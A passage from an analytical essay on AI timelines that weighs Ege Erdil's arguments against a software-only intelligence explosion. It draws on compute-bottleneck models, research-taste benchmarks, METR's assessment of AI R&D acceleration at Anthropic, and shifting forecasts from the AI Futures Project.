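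Erdil considers the objection that AI workers have advantages people lack. A company can train a model once and run any number of copies, whereas every person has to learn separately. It can also use its limited computing power to replace the most productive workers first. He answers that these advantages already exist and have not made AI earn more per unit of computing power than people do. He expects them to matter in the long run, perhaps after AI has automated most of the economy.

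This answer is weak because the revenue came from AI that could not do whole jobs. A system that does 90% of a job may be worth little if an employee still has to supervise all of it, and doing the last 10% could greatly raise its value. Barnett made a similar point on the podcast, and Erdil agreed. Barnett said AI might need several missing abilities together before its economic value grew explosively, so its past impact was a poor guide.

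The industry's average revenue per H100 equivalent has probably not risen much since the essay. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $108 billion a year, or some $5,000 for each of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. Including other companies' AI sales would raise this, perhaps to near $10,000. Anthropic alone earns much more, up to $50 million per megawatt, which is about $70,000 per H100 if each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts. Newer chips do more work with the same power, which would lower the figure per H100 equivalent. Industry averages also include chips used for research and training, so they can be well below what the chips that serve customers earn.

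Some AI labour is already much cheaper than human labour. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), based on early use of the model, puts the cost of employing it as an AI engineer at under $6 an hour. An H100 costs about $2 an hour to run on Dylan Patel's estimate of computing costs, so $6 would pay for roughly three of them, which Erdil's estimate equates to the computing power of three human brains. The model may therefore need as much computing power as an engineer's brain, as Erdil expected, and still cost far less than an engineer's wages. That would make his $20 trillion revenue threshold too high.

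The best models are still too expensive for many uses. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say that Fable 5.2 is not worth its price for many tasks, even though Anthropic made it considerably cheaper than the previous version.

### Video games and laundry

AI has made rapid progress on games, which Erdil had singled out as a test of agency. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent.Space. That benchmark is closer to what Erdil asked for because its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, but they are much shorter and simpler than most commercial games.

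In the November 2026 debate, where he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store for computer games. That would go well beyond the Pokémon test he proposed in March 2025. Dwarkesh Patel also reports Erdil's prediction that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Folding laundry requires the skill with objects that Erdil and Barnett thought evolution had optimized, and a robot that only matched human speed would still fit Erdil's view that AI has little speed advantage at such tasks.

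## Whether AI could speed up its own research without more chips

A software-only singularity would begin when AI could do the work of the people who improve AI software. These AI researchers would find algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. The same chips could then run more and smarter AI researchers, who would find the next improvements sooner. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the loop keeps accelerating only if research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery, and otherwise it slows down.

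Forecasts that full automation is only a few years away, such as those in *AI 2027*, depend heavily on this loop. Erdil's revenue trend puts full automation seven or eight years away even with no slowdown, so reaching it in two or three years would require progress to be several times faster. Erdil gives three reasons to doubt that the loop will speed up progress that much.

### Whether research is easier to automate than other jobs

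AI can bring full automation forward by speeding up its own research only if it learns to do that research well before it can do remote work in general, which Erdil doubts. AI was already fairly good at coding and narrow kinds of reasoning in 2025, but he thinks a researcher's job involves many messy details beyond writing code and interpreting experiments. If researchers are about as hard to replace as other remote workers, the speedup would start too late to change his forecast.

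Eli Lifland replied that AI research will be automated first because AI companies are targeting it and have the data to do it. This is a good answer, because developers can automate one of two equally hard jobs years before the other if they concentrate on it. The length of programming tasks that AI can finish has grown rapidly, which fits Lifland's view.

Tests of research judgment fit it less well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a human researcher about 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published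 in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse at matching the concrete approaches. That test is somewhat unfair to AI, since a good idea that no human published would count against the model.

### Experiments and data as bottlenecks

Erdil's second objection is that AI research needs data and computing power for experiments as well as thinking. If thinking became thousands of times more plentiful but data and computing power stayed the same, he expects their shortage to stop the acceleration.

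Economists often model this with a "constant elasticity of substitution" formula. With equal weight on the two inputs, it is:

speed of progress = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *C* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, both measured relative to today, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute limits the speed of progress, however much labour there is. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, discusses ρ = −0.2 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

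The table applies the formula to other values of ρ, with compute fixed at today's level. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes √(*C* × *L*), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

| ρ | Labour needed for 2× progress | Labour needed for 10× progress | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4× | 100× | none |
| −0.2 | 4.5× | about 800× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 5.2× | impossible | 5.7× |
| −1 | impossible | impossible | 2× |

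A tenfold acceleration is possible only if ρ is above about −0.3, so a small change in ρ could decide whether the loop can be explosive. Nobody has measured ρ well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from patchy data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that labour could easily replace compute in one version of their model, but not in the version that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, so their results support opposite sides of the argument.

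*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) addresses the question more directly by measuring how much more research good judgment can get out of a fixed amount of compute. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, with at least two per problem, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. A model that reached the expert's score in half the chip time would be twice as efficient.

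Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the same happened in research at AI companies, it would be a strong answer to Erdil, because better choices of experiment would substitute for extra chips.

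Other results in *TasteVal* favour Erdil. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of the compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, although none of the human submissions did either. When they hid the scoring method for four problems, which is closer to real research, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 roughly halved, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

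They also tested directly whether more thinking can replace experiments. When they made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost rose by 53%, but the confidence interval for the efficiency gain included zero.

The argument about data is similar. Today's models might need millions of examples of people doing each job, which could take years or decades to collect. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that this would slow the loop but doubts it would stop the acceleration. One reason he gives is that software progress includes learning from less data, so Forethought's version of the loop doesn't depend on a growing supply of it.

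One sceptic has answered online that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that the relevant data does not exist for many jobs. This objection is more convincing for jobs like management or sales than for AI research, where a computer can run the experiment and return a result. A lack of practice and data could therefore leave AI superhuman at research but still unable to do some remote jobs.

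### Advances that only work at large scale

Erdil worked on several attempts to measure how quickly AI software improves, and he thinks researchers understand software progress poorly. The usual measurements are based on the assumption that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same proportion for small and large models. He argues that most of the important advances took a lot of compute to discover and help only at large scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, past rates of software progress would be a bad guide to future ones.

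James Tillman and Davidson discuss this problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Their examples are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and "mixture of experts", in which only part of a model works on each word. Both help only in large models. An AI researcher with little computing power could test such an idea on a small model, see no benefit and wrongly discard it. A company could run fewer, larger tests instead, but then a million AI researchers would be waiting for the results of a few experiments.

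This is probably the hardest of Erdil's objections for outsiders to test, because AI companies keep most of the relevant data private. *TasteVal* cannot be used to test it because every experiment in the paper runs on a single chip.

### A 10% chance, and a slower alternative

Erdil admits that his arguments are "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the ten years after the essay, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles. Even at the recent pace, that stock takes nine or ten months to double, so almost any tenfold acceleration lasting a few months would meet the condition on computing power.

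Erdil also writes that if his arguments fail, the loop has about a 50% chance of happening. His overall estimate of 10% therefore implies only about a 20% chance that the arguments fail, which is fairly high confidence in arguments he calls weak.

Erdil finds a broader kind of explosive growth more plausible, in which AI automates much of the economy and the extra output pays for more chips, data and research together. Because this growth can begin only after AI has automated a great deal of work, it does little to make full automation arrive sooner.

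Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on AI forums, objected that studying the human economy misses the main question. If a data center full of AI researchers can improve its own software, trends in wages and chip sales are little help in predicting when that will start. This is a fair criticism of the revenue argument, but it doesn't address Erdil's claim that those researchers would soon need chips and data that only the wider economy can supply.

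### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already accelerating its own development comes from Anthropic, which allowed METR to examine its research for 11 weeks up to late October 2026. METR's staff reviewed internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

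The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

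METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR found no bottleneck holding back further progress. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

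A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, which Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

- Overall progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
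- Algorithms depend on both labour and experimental compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, the speedup in labour has to be the square of this, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so maintaining it takes a still larger speedup, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's result. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, so the agreement is only weak support.

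If METR is right, Erdil was wrong to expect that algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. Anthropic's progress appears to have doubled while people still do most office work. The doubling also suggests that AI can speed up researchers' work without replacing them completely. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

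The result is much weaker evidence about whether the loop could speed up algorithmic progress tenfold. In the table above, doubling the speed of progress takes 4 to 5 times as much labour whether the speedup has no ceiling or a ceiling of 5.7 times, so a doubling counts against the most severe bottleneck but can't distinguish between these two cases. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing, whereas the loop has to work with a roughly fixed stock of chips. METR measured progress on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so the acceleration may be smaller in the messy work that Erdil thinks makes research hard to automate.

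### How the forecasts moved

METR's estimate surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) The AI Futures Project, which had already shortened its forecasts twice in 2026, then shortened them again.

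| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| First-quarter update | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 |

The first three rows give medians, and the first two come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last row uses a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). An Automated Coder replaces a company's software engineers, while a SAR is good enough that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. Lifland's change was therefore very large. In August his median for the Automated Coder was 2030, and by November he expected the SAR in 2027.

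Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. They take METR's numbers to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. Either the model or the observation could have been wrong, and they mostly concluded that the model was. They then used several methods to forecast SAR, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. These forecasts are not independent, because many of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about its own staff. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

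Full automation of remote work is closer to another of the group's milestones, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group's members gave it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Erdil's median in the November debate was 2040.

Most of that gap comes from disagreement about a software-only singularity. Erdil told Patel there was a 10 to 20% chance of one in the next three years, and described it as perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029.

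Erdil's own estimate has risen since the essay. The essay's 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while his later estimate of 10 to 20% over three years is between 3 and 7% a year. The later estimate is also for a larger acceleration, since ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speedup, twice what the essay's event required. His remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo is about how much to infer from the evidence so far. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. Erdil does not think anyone has shown that the feedback loop would get that far before it stalls.
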